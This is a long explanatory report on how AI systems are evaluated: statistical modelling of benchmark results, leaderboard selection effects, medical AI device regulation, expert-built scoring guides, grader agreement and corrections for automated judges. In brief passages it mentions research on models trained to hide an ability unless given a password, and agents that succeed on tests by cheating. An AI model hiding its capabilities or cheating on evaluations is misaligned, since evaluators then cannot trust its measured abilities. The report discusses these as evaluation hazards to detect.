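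One example uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants. AISI ran four models, usually with ten attempts per task, and varied how much reasoning two of them did. On most tasks, a model either succeeded every time or failed every time. If this were true of every task, the correlation between attempts would be 1 and the design effect would be 10, so 1,650 attempts would give no more information than 165.

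HiBayES deals with this by giving each task its own success rate:

correct ~ Binomial(n, θ), where θ ~ Beta(pφ, (1 − p)φ)

Here n is the number of attempts and θ is the success rate on the task. The expected rate, p, depends on the AI model, the task, its difficulty level and the amount of reasoning. φ controls how close θ stays to p. When φ is small, success rates can cluster near 0 and 1, as they did on GAIA.

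This version predicted the data better than one that did not let the success rates vary in this way. Its results suggested that more reasoning helped OpenAI's o3-mini on easy, medium and hard tasks, but o1 only on easy and medium ones.

In another example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions, for a simple average of about 78% over all the answers. HiBayES put the overall score halfway between the two subjects, at about 65%. Luettgau and colleagues say that the simple average overestimates the model's performance. But the halfway figure measures something different, because it gives coding and reasoning equal weight. A programmer would probably want the 47% coding score instead of either overall figure.

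They also suggest treating two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is too loose. If one model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts and another in 400 of 1,000, the second model's interval is about 37% to 43%, which is well inside the first model's. But the first model could still have a true success rate of 15% or 55%, because the evaluators haven't tested it enough.

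### When the best result is the one people see

Many people learn about AI models from leaderboards, where a small difference in score can decide the order. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) looked at 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the difference was too small to support the claim that the higher-ranked model was better.

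Developers can make this worse by testing many versions of a model privately and publishing only the best result. Meta, for example, tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on another public ranking platform before one release. If 27 versions were equally good, and their scores had independent errors with a standard error of two points, the highest score would be about four points too high on average.

Versions of the same model usually make many of the same mistakes, so testing several of them calls for a smaller correction than testing the same number of independent versions. In the scenarios that Yang and Chen consider, 27 related versions need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. Outsiders can't calculate the right correction unless the developer says how many versions it tested and how similar they were.

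If researchers test 20 differences at the usual 5% level and none of them is real, they should still expect one to look significant by chance. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) handles this well by applying a correction to its main comparisons and labelling the others exploratory, so readers know to trust them less.

### How many benchmarks use statistics

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how researchers design and analyse benchmarks for language models. They started with 46,114 articles published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine reviewers kept 445 of those and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

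Only 16.0% of the benchmarks (about 71) used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Bean and colleagues recommend that researchers report the uncertainty of every main score and explain why they have enough questions. Of the articles, 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

People who estimate generalised accuracy usually treat a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a larger population, but only 7.0% of the benchmarks in the review relied entirely on random sampling. In 12.3%, the questions came only from datasets that were easy to obtain.

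Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME mathematics competition, which bans calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on these questions is a poor guide to how it would do with larger numbers. The standard error doesn't reflect this problem, because it measures only how much scores would vary between samples of similar questions.

Two people independently assessed only 46 of the review's articles, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review, and practice may have improved since 2024. Even so, 16.0% is so low that a few mistakes by the reviewers would not change the conclusion.

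### Errors that more data won't fix

A margin of error covers only random variation. Suppose 18% of the answers in the answer key for a 2,500-question benchmark are wrong. A model that answered every question correctly would score 82%, with a margin of about 1.5 points. With 10,000 questions and the same error rate, the margin would shrink to 0.8 points, but the score would still be 18 points too low. Similarly, an automated judge that is consistently too generous would make scores too high, however many questions there were.

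Wrong answer keys can distort other measurements even more. The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* gives an example from τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. The Princeton researchers had measured how well agents' confidence predicted their failures. If the key was wrong, an agent that was confident and correct looked overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, almost every agent's score on this measure improved.

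Unrealistic tasks cause a similar problem. AISI could run a model on its simulated corporate network 10,000 times and learn the success rate almost exactly, but no statistical method could turn that into the rate on a network with active defenders.

Statisticians can, however, help specialists find some of these faults. A question that a GLMM estimates to be unusually difficult may be hard, or its reference answer may be wrong. A chemist with time to check only 20 of 200 questions would probably find more errors by starting with the ones that look most difficult than by choosing at random.

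## Medical device specialists: intended use, reference diagnoses and clinical evidence

A benchmark score describes how well an AI system does a set of tasks. A medical device assessor has the narrower job of deciding whether a product is safe and effective for a stated use, patient group and type of user. For example, software that looks for tumours on lung scans could be good for screening smokers without symptoms if a radiologist reviews every result, but dangerous if a family doctor relied on it to send home patients with a cough.

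In October 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) jointly published ten principles for medical devices that use machine learning. The first principle in MHRA's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021) is to use multidisciplinary expertise throughout a product's life. The regulators say that to build a safe and useful device, developers need to understand how it will fit into clinical work and what benefits and risks it brings to patients.

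The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which regulators coordinate their rules, issued its own ten principles in January 2025. Al-Faruque and Mezher (2025), in *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents*, call them practically identical to the 2021 set. That is fair for the headings, but IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) adds some useful detail. It includes understanding the intended use in the first principle, alongside multidisciplinary expertise. It also recommends that manufacturers explain how they chose their reference diagnoses and do more testing on outside data when the risk is higher. Neither set contains numerical thresholds, so specialists have to decide what is good enough for each product.

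### Intended use and risk class

The *intended use* is the manufacturer's statement of what a product is for, including who will use it and on which patients. The lung software's intended use might be to help radiologists find possible cancers on scans of smokers aged 50 to 80 who have no symptoms. Radiologists and lung specialists can judge whether that would help anyone. A regulatory affairs specialist works out which legal risk class the statement puts the product in.

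A small change in use can decide whether medical device rules apply. AI scribes record medical appointments and draft the notes. Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026) explains that some people have thought a scribe isn't a medical device if a doctor reviews and confirms each draft. Opinion now seems to be moving towards treating scribes as devices, and even requiring assessment by a *notified body*, an organisation that an EU member state designates to check that certain products meet EU law before sale.

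People also use products in ways the manufacturer never intended, so *CORE-MD clinical risk score for regulatory evaluation of artificial intelligence-based medical device* (Rademakers, Biasin and colleagues, 2025) advises assessors to consider a product's most critical possible use from the start.

### Who decides the true diagnosis

Evaluators can count the software's mistakes only if they know which patients really had cancer. The *reference standard* is the best available method for determining the true answer. For a suspicious spot on a lung scan, it could be a pathologist's examination of tissue, another scan a year later, or the opinion of a panel of radiologists. The pathologist's answer is usually the most certain, but doctors don't take tissue from patients whose scans look normal, so a study that relied on tissue alone would not detect the cancers that everyone had missed.

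Panel members also disagree. Suppose three radiologists label 1,000 scans, agree on 800 and split two to one on the other 200. The manufacturer could accept the majority view, ask a senior radiologist to settle the split cases, wait for follow-up scans, or drop the split cases. Dropping them removes the hardest part of the test. If the software is right on 95% of the agreed cases and 70% of the split ones, its accuracy across all 1,000 scans is 90%, but the manufacturer would report 95%. The radiologists should also label the scans without seeing the software's output, because some of them would probably follow it.

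When a disease is rare, small errors in the reference standard can make accurate software look inaccurate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people have cancer, and the panel providing the reference diagnoses misses 10 of them and wrongly labels 1% of the healthy people, or 99, as having cancer. Software that never made a mistake would match only 90 of the panel's 189 positive labels, so it would appear to miss more than half of all cancers.

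IMDRF wants manufacturers to base the reference standard on broad consensus, where it exists, and on appropriate expertise. Manufacturers should also document why the standard suits the intended use and understand its limitations. IMDRF's principles don't specify how many radiologists a panel needs or how it should resolve disagreements. A statistician can measure how often the panel disagreed and recalculate the software's results under each method of resolving disagreements. If the software performs well under only one method, clinicians have reason to doubt it.

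### Data from patients the developer has never seen

An epidemiologist or biostatistician should check who is in the test data. The 2021 principles call for enough patients of the relevant ages, sexes and ethnic groups, and the later version adds location and medical condition. Both also require the test data to be independent of the training data. Putting one scan of a patient in the training set and another in the test set breaks this rule, because the software may pick up features peculiar to that patient. Having data from the same hospital or scanner in both sets can cause the same problem.

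Rademakers and colleagues distinguish three levels of testing:

- In internal validation, the test data come from the same institution, equipment, observers and group of patients as the training data.
- In narrow external validation, some of these things differ.
- In broad external validation, the manufacturer tests on separate data from different centres, equipment, times, observers and groups of patients.

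A hypothetical hospital that scans its sickest patients on one machine shows why the levels matter. Software trained there could learn to associate that machine's slightly grainy images with cancer. It would do well on new patients at the same hospital, but much worse at a hospital that uses the same machine for everyone. Testing it on another 10,000 scans from the first hospital would not reveal the fault, just as writing more questions about the same few sources does little to improve a benchmark. Rademakers and colleagues warn that machine learning is prone to such spurious relationships, and that some errors show up only when people use a product in ordinary care.

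### What a positive result means

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with a disease whom a test correctly flags. *Specificity* is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. Suppose the lung software achieves 90% on both. It would be natural to assume that nine out of ten alerts are right, but that depends on the *prevalence*, which is the share of the people tested who have the disease. The table shows what would happen to 10,000 people at two levels of prevalence:

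| | 1% have cancer | 20% have cancer |
|---|---|---|
| People with cancer | 100 | 2,000 |
| Correct alerts | 90 | 1,800 |
| False alerts | 990 | 800 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 8.3% | 69.2% |
| Missed cancers | 10 | 200 |
| Share of clear results that are correct | 99.9% | 97.3% |

The share of alerts that are correct is the *positive predictive value*:

(sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

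The 1% column could describe a screening programme, and the 20% column a clinic for patients whose doctors already suspect cancer. The software is identical in both places, but in the screening programme 11 of every 12 alerts are false.

Raising the sensitivity to 100% would find every cancer, but it would increase the share of correct alerts only from 8.3% to 9.2%, because it would add ten correct alerts and leave all 990 false ones. To make half of the alerts correct, the developer would have to raise the specificity from 90% to about 99.1%.

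Test data can easily make alerts look more reliable than they would be in practice. Cancers are rare, so a developer might collect 500 scans with cancer and 500 without, and on those scans 90% of the alerts would be right. Overall accuracy can also mislead. At 1% prevalence, software that never raised an alert would be right about 99% of people. Rademakers and colleagues warn that standard measures can hide poor performance when a condition is rare. They suggest using the area under the precision-recall curve. The curve shows how the share of correct alerts changes as the developer adjusts the software to catch more cases.

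Sensitivity and specificity can vary between settings too. Patients with symptoms often have larger tumours, which are easier to find, so sensitivity measured in a specialist clinic may be higher than it would be in screening. An epidemiologist can estimate the prevalence where people will use the product. Clinicians and patients, who know what the extra scans and biopsies involve, should decide whether 11 false alerts for each correct one is acceptable.

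### The clinician and the software together

False alerts also affect the radiologist, who may well dismiss the twelfth alert after dismissing eleven in a row. Testing the software alone can't measure how often this happens, so both sets of principles emphasise the performance of the clinician and the AI together. IMDRF's considerations include users' skills, how well they understand the output, whether they rely on it too much, and misuse the manufacturer could reasonably foresee.

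Human factors specialists, who study how people use equipment, test whether software improves clinicians' decisions. In one common design, radiologists read the same scans with and without the software, several weeks apart so that they don't remember the scans. The improvement may be much smaller than the score the software gets on its own would suggest.

Rademakers and colleagues don't think that planning for a doctor to check every result is enough to make a product low-risk. One reason is that inexperienced users, who might benefit most from such software, may be the least able to oversee it. The novices in Active Site's laboratory had a similar problem, since they often couldn't tell when a model had given them the wrong materials. Another reason is that human oversight can make results worse if the software is faster and more accurate than the person supervising it.

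### Security, drift and updates

For medical devices, cybersecurity specialists need to find out whether someone could alter the scans or the software, and whether the clinic could keep working if the system failed. The 2021 principles cover the authenticity and integrity of data, and the later version adds confidentiality and availability.

A product can also perform worse after sale without any change to its code, for example if a hospital buys a new scanner or a screening programme starts inviting younger people, among whom cancer is rarer. Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* reports that manufacturers evaluate many AI devices on the US market mainly with past data or fixed benchmarks. The FDA noted that these methods are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions.

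Epidemiologists and hospital safety staff can keep measuring a device's performance after it is sold, but they will find some mistakes much sooner than others. A false alert is usually found within weeks because someone investigates it. A missed cancer may take a year or more to appear, perhaps at another hospital, and may never be linked to the software.

Updates are a problem too, because the regulator assessed an earlier version. National Law Review reports that the FDA issued final guidance in August 2025 on *predetermined change control plans*, in which a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

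In April 2026 the international regulators' group IMDRF published a draft of its *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a longer document that builds on the group's ten principles.

### How much evidence to require before sale

Clinical studies take time, and patients who would benefit from a good product have to wait until they are finished. CORE-MD, an EU-funded project on evidence for high-risk medical devices, set up a task force to recommend how to evaluate medical AI software. The task force proposed a score for deciding how much evidence a manufacturer should collect before sale and how much it can collect afterwards.

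Its members included clinicians who had used AI to analyse medical images, clinicians with computer science qualifications, engineers, regulatory specialists, lawyers, and doctors from national regulators. Manufacturers were not primary members, but their trade associations sat on an advisory board. The published list of backgrounds does not include statisticians, cybersecurity specialists or patients, though some members may well have had expertise in statistics or cybersecurity.

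The task force also asked clinical experts to vote on its proposals, 33 in the first round and 26 in the second, and adopted only statements that at least 70% supported. 80% supported the idea of a score, and 88% agreed that low-risk products with a clear benefit could go on sale with less evidence if the manufacturer had to collect more afterwards.

The score has four parts, each worth one to three points:

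| Part | One point | Three points |
|---|---|---|
| Link between output and condition | Strong, and easy for a person to oversee | Weak, with no possibility of oversight |
| Technical validation | Broad external | Internal only |
| Patient's condition | Non-serious | Critical |
| Function of the output | Informs | Diagnoses or treats |

The total therefore runs from 4 to 12. Rademakers and colleagues recommend extensive evaluation before sale, whatever the total, if the last two parts add up to at least 5, or if those two plus technical validation add up to at least 6.

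Software that diagnoses lung cancer would get three points for its function and at least two for the seriousness of the condition, so it would need extensive evaluation however well the developer had validated it. Software that only informs doctors about a critical condition would get four points for the two together, and could avoid extensive evaluation only with broad external validation. This gives developers a good reason to test their products at other hospitals early.

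The first part rewards output that is easy to check, such as an outline drawn over a scan. The score gives no credit for a manufacturer's plan to have someone check the output, because the value of the check depends on who does it.

Adding up points is crude because it treats one step towards weaker validation as equal to one step towards a more serious disease. Rademakers and colleagues accept that their score could seem oversimplified and say researchers should now evaluate it. The score has no official status and does not cover large language models.

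### An outside assessment of lung cancer software

The French company Median Technologies makes eyonis LCS, which marks each nodule (a small spot) on a lung scan and estimates how likely it is to be cancerous. *Nos clients témoignent*, published in April 2026 by LNE, France's national metrology and testing laboratory, describes two assignments LNE carried out for Median.

In the first, LNE reviewed documents on how Median designs, develops and evaluates its AI. It then spent a day with the teams and reported on how mature their processes were. In the second, it assessed the system's performance. LNE drew up an evaluation plan for each of the system's four functions, setting out the task, the data, the measures and the procedure. It then tested two of the most critical functions and compared the results with Median's own, which were similar.

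An outside check is especially useful here because the team that develops Median's AI also creates the reference data for evaluating it. If the team were wrong about what a malignant nodule looks like, the same mistake could affect both the product and its test. LNE's separate method could reveal errors in Median's calculations, but finding errors in the reference diagnoses would require independent radiologists to re-read some of the scans. The published account doesn't mention anyone doing that.

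Median says the similar results demonstrate that performance holds up in the real world. The evidence described doesn't establish this, because two evaluators can agree about how software performs on one set of scans even if it would do badly at a new hospital. The account omits the source of the test scans, the sensitivity, the specificity and the number of patients. It is also a client testimonial that LNE uses to promote its services.

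The assessment did not authorise the product for sale. Median was still seeking the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements, and hoped that LNE's work would make its dealings with a notified body easier.

### The law in Europe and the United States

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts products into classes from I to III, and a separate regulation covers laboratory tests. AboutPharma's *Regolamenti dispositivi* explains that software providing information for diagnosis or treatment currently belongs in class IIa or higher, which requires assessment by an outside organisation called a notified body. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, an AI device that needs this assessment also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. Most diagnostic AI therefore falls under both the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act.

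The AI Act's high-risk duties, which include technical documentation and accuracy requirements, do not yet apply to medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the law moved the deadline for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the trade association MedTech Europe complains that industrial AI won an exemption and medical devices did not. It would prefer manufacturers to meet the AI requirements through the existing device regulations.

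The device rules may change before 2028. The European Commission has proposed moving some software that informs or guides care in non-serious situations into class I, where manufacturers declare their own products compliant. Because the AI Act's high-risk category depends on outside assessment, these products would apparently not have its high-risk duties either. However, Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) does not expect the European Parliament's draft to let much more software into class I, so the effect may be small.

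On 3 December 2026, Parliament's health committee voted 28 to 3, with 6 abstentions, for a version of the reform that would also remove requirements duplicated in the AI Act and the device rules. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the full Parliament was due to vote between 14 and 17 December, before negotiations with the member states. Manufacturers therefore can't be sure what their duties will be, although they know when those duties are due to start.

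In the United States, the FDA issued its broadest guidance on AI devices as a draft. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes the 67-page document, which covers risks, data and user interfaces from development onwards. The agency's later list of planned publications still included the final version. In January 2026, the FDA did finalise separate guidance to help manufacturers of decision-support software work out whether it is a medical device.

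### Generative AI in medical devices

Software that gives a yes-or-no answer about a collapsed lung can be evaluated by its sensitivity and specificity. A generative model that drafts a whole X-ray report could mention dozens of findings, leave some out, invent others, and word the report differently each time. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes two such products for chest X-rays, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, which draft text for a radiologist to review. In 2026 the FDA gave both its Breakthrough designation, which helps with development and review but is not approval.

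In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might regulate these devices. The agency's web page, FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The main idea is to evaluate a device a little like a doctor, because nobody can test every input it might receive. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) sets out the two stages:

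1. Benchmarking would test the device's clinical knowledge, safety behaviour, communication and ability to generalise.
2. Clinical confirmation would test it in real or realistic conditions. The manufacturer could use past patients' data, run the device alongside normal care without letting it affect decisions, or carry out a new clinical study if the risk justified one.

Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) adds that manufacturers would choose the scoring rubrics, expert adjudicators and acceptance criteria in advance. This is a valuable safeguard for open-ended answers because two good radiologists can write quite different reports on the same X-ray, and a manufacturer that chose its adjudicators afterwards could pick those who favoured its product.

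The comparison with doctors is limited because AI models can do well on PhD-level questions and still fail at seemingly simple tasks. A medical exam covers only a small part of what a doctor needs to know, but we can reasonably assume that someone who can diagnose a rare disease can also read a dosage correctly. That assumption is less safe for AI models, so the second stage has to cover more for a model than for a newly qualified doctor.

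Many of these products run on a general-purpose model from another company. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA says the device manufacturer must evaluate the finished product, not just the model inside it. The model's developer could voluntarily file information with the FDA for device manufacturers to refer to. The agency also wants to know how manufacturers would detect and respond to updates to the model.

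The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product is sold if there is strong monitoring afterwards, much as the CORE-MD task force recommends for low-risk products. For generative AI, this approach depends on someone noticing when a fluent report is wrong. Covington points out that the FDA's paper doesn't specify how much evidence each level of risk would require, or settle which generative AI functions count as medical devices. The FDA received more than 500 comments, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that commenters gave competing advice.

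### Models with no single intended use

People use the same general-purpose model to write poems, fix software and ask about chest pain. It has no defined group of patients or users, and no single reference standard covers all of its answers. But evaluators can still define a use for each claim they want to test, as a threat model does for dangerous capabilities.

The FDA's focus on the finished product also suggests a sensible division of work. A model's developer can test for dangers that arise in many uses, while a company that turns the model into a medical product tests it for that purpose. The second company would still need to run its own tests even if the model had scored well on a general medical benchmark, because the company may have changed the instructions, the interface and who sees the answers.

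The arithmetic of rare conditions also applies to the filters that developers use to detect dangerous requests. Suppose a filter has a sensitivity and specificity of 99%, and one request in 10,000 is dangerous. Out of a million requests, the filter would flag 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be correct. A developer who banned every flagged user would nearly always ban the wrong person. Having biologists review every alert would require many biologists, since they would have to check about 10,000 alerts for every million requests.

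Device law also lets a manufacturer limit its claims. If the intended use covers only adults, the manufacturer doesn't need evidence about children, although it must consider foreseeable misuse. The developer of a general-purpose model can't reduce the risk of biological weapons by stating that the model is not for making them, because an attacker would ignore the statement.

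## How specialists and machine learning engineers produce one result together

When a virologist and an engineer work on the same test, each relies on work they can't fully check. The engineer doesn't know whether the scoring guide is right, and the virologist doesn't know whether a poor answer comes from a gap in the model's knowledge or a badly configured tool. They therefore pass the work back and forth. Specialists turn what they know into tasks and a scoring guide, engineers set up the model to perform as well as it can, both groups read the records of what it did, and somebody decides the final scores.

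### Turning expertise into a scoring guide

A computer can easily score multiple-choice answers, but Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen explain in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that evaluators can learn much more from other formats. For open-ended answers, somebody has to write down what a good answer contains. This is hard because experts often recognise good work without being able to say exactly why it is good.

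*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how specialists and developers tried to work together. For 12 weeks in the summer of 2025, Szymanski joined a team at a private American university that was building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The team had three developers, and the experts were consultants from the university's teaching centre, who give lecturers this kind of advice in person. Szymanski observed about 71 hours of work and interviewed both groups.

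The developers wanted examples of good advice to compare with the chatbot's. Recording real consultations might have damaged the trust between lecturers and consultants, and staged conversations with four participants produced too little material. So the developers built a second chatbot that played a lecturer with a problem, and 18 experts typed advice to it. This produced more than 130 conversations, but the work was repetitive, and one expert could manage only two or three at a time.

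The developers drafted the scoring guide themselves from online advice about good practice, but found it too generic. They then held three 90-minute workshops to improve it, each with two experts. An automated judge would apply the finished guide, so the experts had to assess the judge's instructions. Several kept assessing the chatbot instead, and one said it took a while to work out "what we were actually evaluating".

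Suppose the chatbot tells a lecturer to hold more discussions but doesn't ask how many students are in the class. An expert would naturally say what the chatbot should have replied, but the developers need a general rule that the judge can apply to hundreds of other conversations, such as "the reply asks about the class before recommending a method".

The experts understood the task better once they saw sample marks with the judge's explanations. They also wanted to read the criteria before the workshop. During it, they wanted to change the wording and immediately see how the marks changed, but the team had no tool for this, so the experts made only minor edits. Building that tool seems a better use of an engineer's time than holding a fourth workshop.

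Experts then tried marking whole conversations, but found it so tedious that the developers took over, as they thought they had learned how the experts would apply the criteria. The developers also dropped some criteria on which almost every answer got full marks. That makes sense for comparing two models, but could be a mistake in a safety test, where a rule against revealing a student's medical history is worth keeping even if every model passes.

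Szymanski and colleagues studied one team at one university, where the experts trusted the developers as colleagues. Their account is good evidence that these misunderstandings happen, but not of how common they are.

### What engineers add

A security specialist who tests a model only by typing questions into a chat window will probably underestimate it, because with a command line it can scan a network, read error messages, correct its commands and try again.

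AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists what engineers can do beyond asking a question. They can prompt the model to break the task into parts, give it tools, generate several answers and pick the best, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. AISI cites research suggesting that such methods can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training. The checklist also includes running a pilot, looking for gross failures and recording what didn't work so that colleagues don't repeat it.

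Giving a model more tokens can matter as much as giving it a better prompt. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI's researchers gave models 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on five public benchmarks. Published tests typically allow about 64,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam and one million on FrontierMath. When a conversation grew too long for the model to handle, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary. The model could also submit up to 999 answers.

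AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token budget from one million to ten million improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. Models solved about 8% of AISI's own cyber tasks only with budgets of at least ten million tokens. The estimated time horizon of the best models, at 80% reliability, rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget increased from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. A security specialist who saw only the 2-hour estimate would have a very different idea of the threat.

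More computing power doesn't improve results on every test. On HealthBench, where a model's replies to medical conversations are marked against doctors' criteria, every model stopped improving within the usual computing budget. AISI thinks extra computing power helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

Engineers need a specialist's advice about what feedback to give the model during a test. In half of the main experiments, the software told the model whether each answer was right. This feedback is fair in a test of password guessing, because a real attacker sees whether the password works. But it would be misleading in a test of advice on growing cells, because a beginner may wait days to find out that something went wrong and may never learn why.

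It is also hard to know when engineers have tried enough ways to bring out a model's abilities. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have sometimes found hidden abilities in models long after release. In the study, researchers trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Because they knew the ability was there, they could check which methods found it.

After the runs, specialists and engineers should both read the transcripts. An engineer can recognise a tool that crashed, while a specialist can recognise a sound plan that the model abandoned too early. AISI's evaluations generate thousands of transcripts, according to its *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025). Nobody can read them all, so the teams need to read a sample. It should include successes, since some may come from cheating.

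### How much graders agree

The developers in Szymanski's study thought they could mark like the experts. To test such a belief, both groups can mark the same answers without seeing each other's marks. Suppose an engineer and a biologist each mark 100 answers:

| | Biologist accepts | Biologist rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer accepts | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Engineer rejects | 10 | 10 | 20 |
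| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 answers, which sounds good. But each accepts 80% of the answers, so they would often agree even if they marked at random. Both would accept 64% of the answers (0.8 × 0.8) and both would reject 4% (0.2 × 0.2), which makes 68% agreement by chance. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much better they did than that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

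The engineer and the biologist agreed on 80% of the answers, and chance alone would produce 68% agreement, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The engineer is therefore a poor substitute for the biologist, having accepted half of the 20 answers the biologist rejected.

Kappa also depends on how many answers are good. If each grader had accepted 50 answers and they still agreed on 80, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.60. Evaluators should therefore publish the whole table and read the disputed answers to see whether the guide is vague or the graders disagree about the science.

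### Automated judges that learn from experts

Specialists can't mark every answer from every new model, so evaluators often want an automated judge that marks as the specialists would. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe a way to build one in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, and they tried it on chatbots' answers about the news. Most of them work at Forum AI, which developed the method.

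Senior experts first assessed real answers and explained their reasoning. Forum AI turned these explanations into written standards, and other experts used the standards to label answers independently. A senior expert settled disagreements. Engineers then adjusted the judge to match the labels as closely as they could, and tested it on answers they had set aside. They weren't allowed to change the standards at this stage, so they couldn't redefine a good answer to suit the judge.

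| What they labelled | Agreement between two experts (alpha) | Judge's match with final expert labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source cited | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether the answer is politically neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of any political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. F1, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of the judge's labels that are right with the share of true cases the judge finds. It doesn't correct for chance, so the judge's F1 of 0.97 doesn't mean the judge was more reliable than the experts.

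The experts' agreement on political lean fell just short of 0.67, the minimum Goldfarb and colleagues had set. An automated judge can learn to reproduce the final labels on such a question, but another senior expert might have settled the disputed cases differently.

Two AI coding agents also built judges without expert guidance. On spotting problematic sources, the expert-guided judge agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for the other two. This difference may exaggerate the value of the experts' reasoning, because the experts counted commercial and informal sources as problematic, while the agents had only a minimal description of the task. A written definition of "problematic" might have closed much of the gap. Even the expert-guided judge correlated only weakly with the experts (0.37) when rating the overall quality of an answer's sources.

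### Correcting the judge's errors

Even a good judge makes mistakes, and they distort the score in a predictable way. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, treat the judge like a medical test, with sensitivity as the share of correct answers it accepts and specificity as the share of incorrect answers it rejects. If evaluators know both, they can estimate the true share of correct answers:

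true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and accepts 60% of a model's answers. The true share of correct answers is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3/0.6, or 50%. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 45 of the 50 correct ones and 15 of the 50 incorrect ones, which makes 60.

The same judge would accept only 84% of the answers from a model that was right 90% of the time. The judge makes the weaker model look better than it is and the stronger one look worse, so a true gap of 40 points appears as 24. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge accepts correct and incorrect answers equally often, and no formula can recover the true rate.

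Specialists still have to mark a *calibration set*, a sample of answers that shows how often the judge is wrong. Suppose they mark 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers for this judge. The corrected score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 9 points, however many other answers the judge marked. If the specialists instead marked 200 of the model's answers without using the judge, the margin would be about 7 points. Evaluators would therefore be paying for the judge and getting a less precise result. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, however, would reduce the margin to about 3 points.

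This can happen in practice. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on people's preferences between chatbot answers, and human marking alone would have been more precise than any of them. On an easier benchmark, a fairly small model beat human marking.

The correction also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the calibration set as in the test. Suppose specialists calibrated it on an old model's obvious mistakes, and a new model makes subtler ones. If the judge's specificity has fallen from 0.7 to 0.5, an observed rate of 60% corresponds to a true rate of 25%, but evaluators who haven't noticed the fall will still report 50%. Specialists should therefore mark a fresh sample for each important new model.

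The correction is still needed when agreement is high. Arawjo (2026) shows this in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, using 860 real student essays on four topics. Six language models marked the essays. On a random sample, their average mark agreed with trained human raters at a kappa of 0.66, using a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Many researchers would call that "substantial" agreement and trust the marks.

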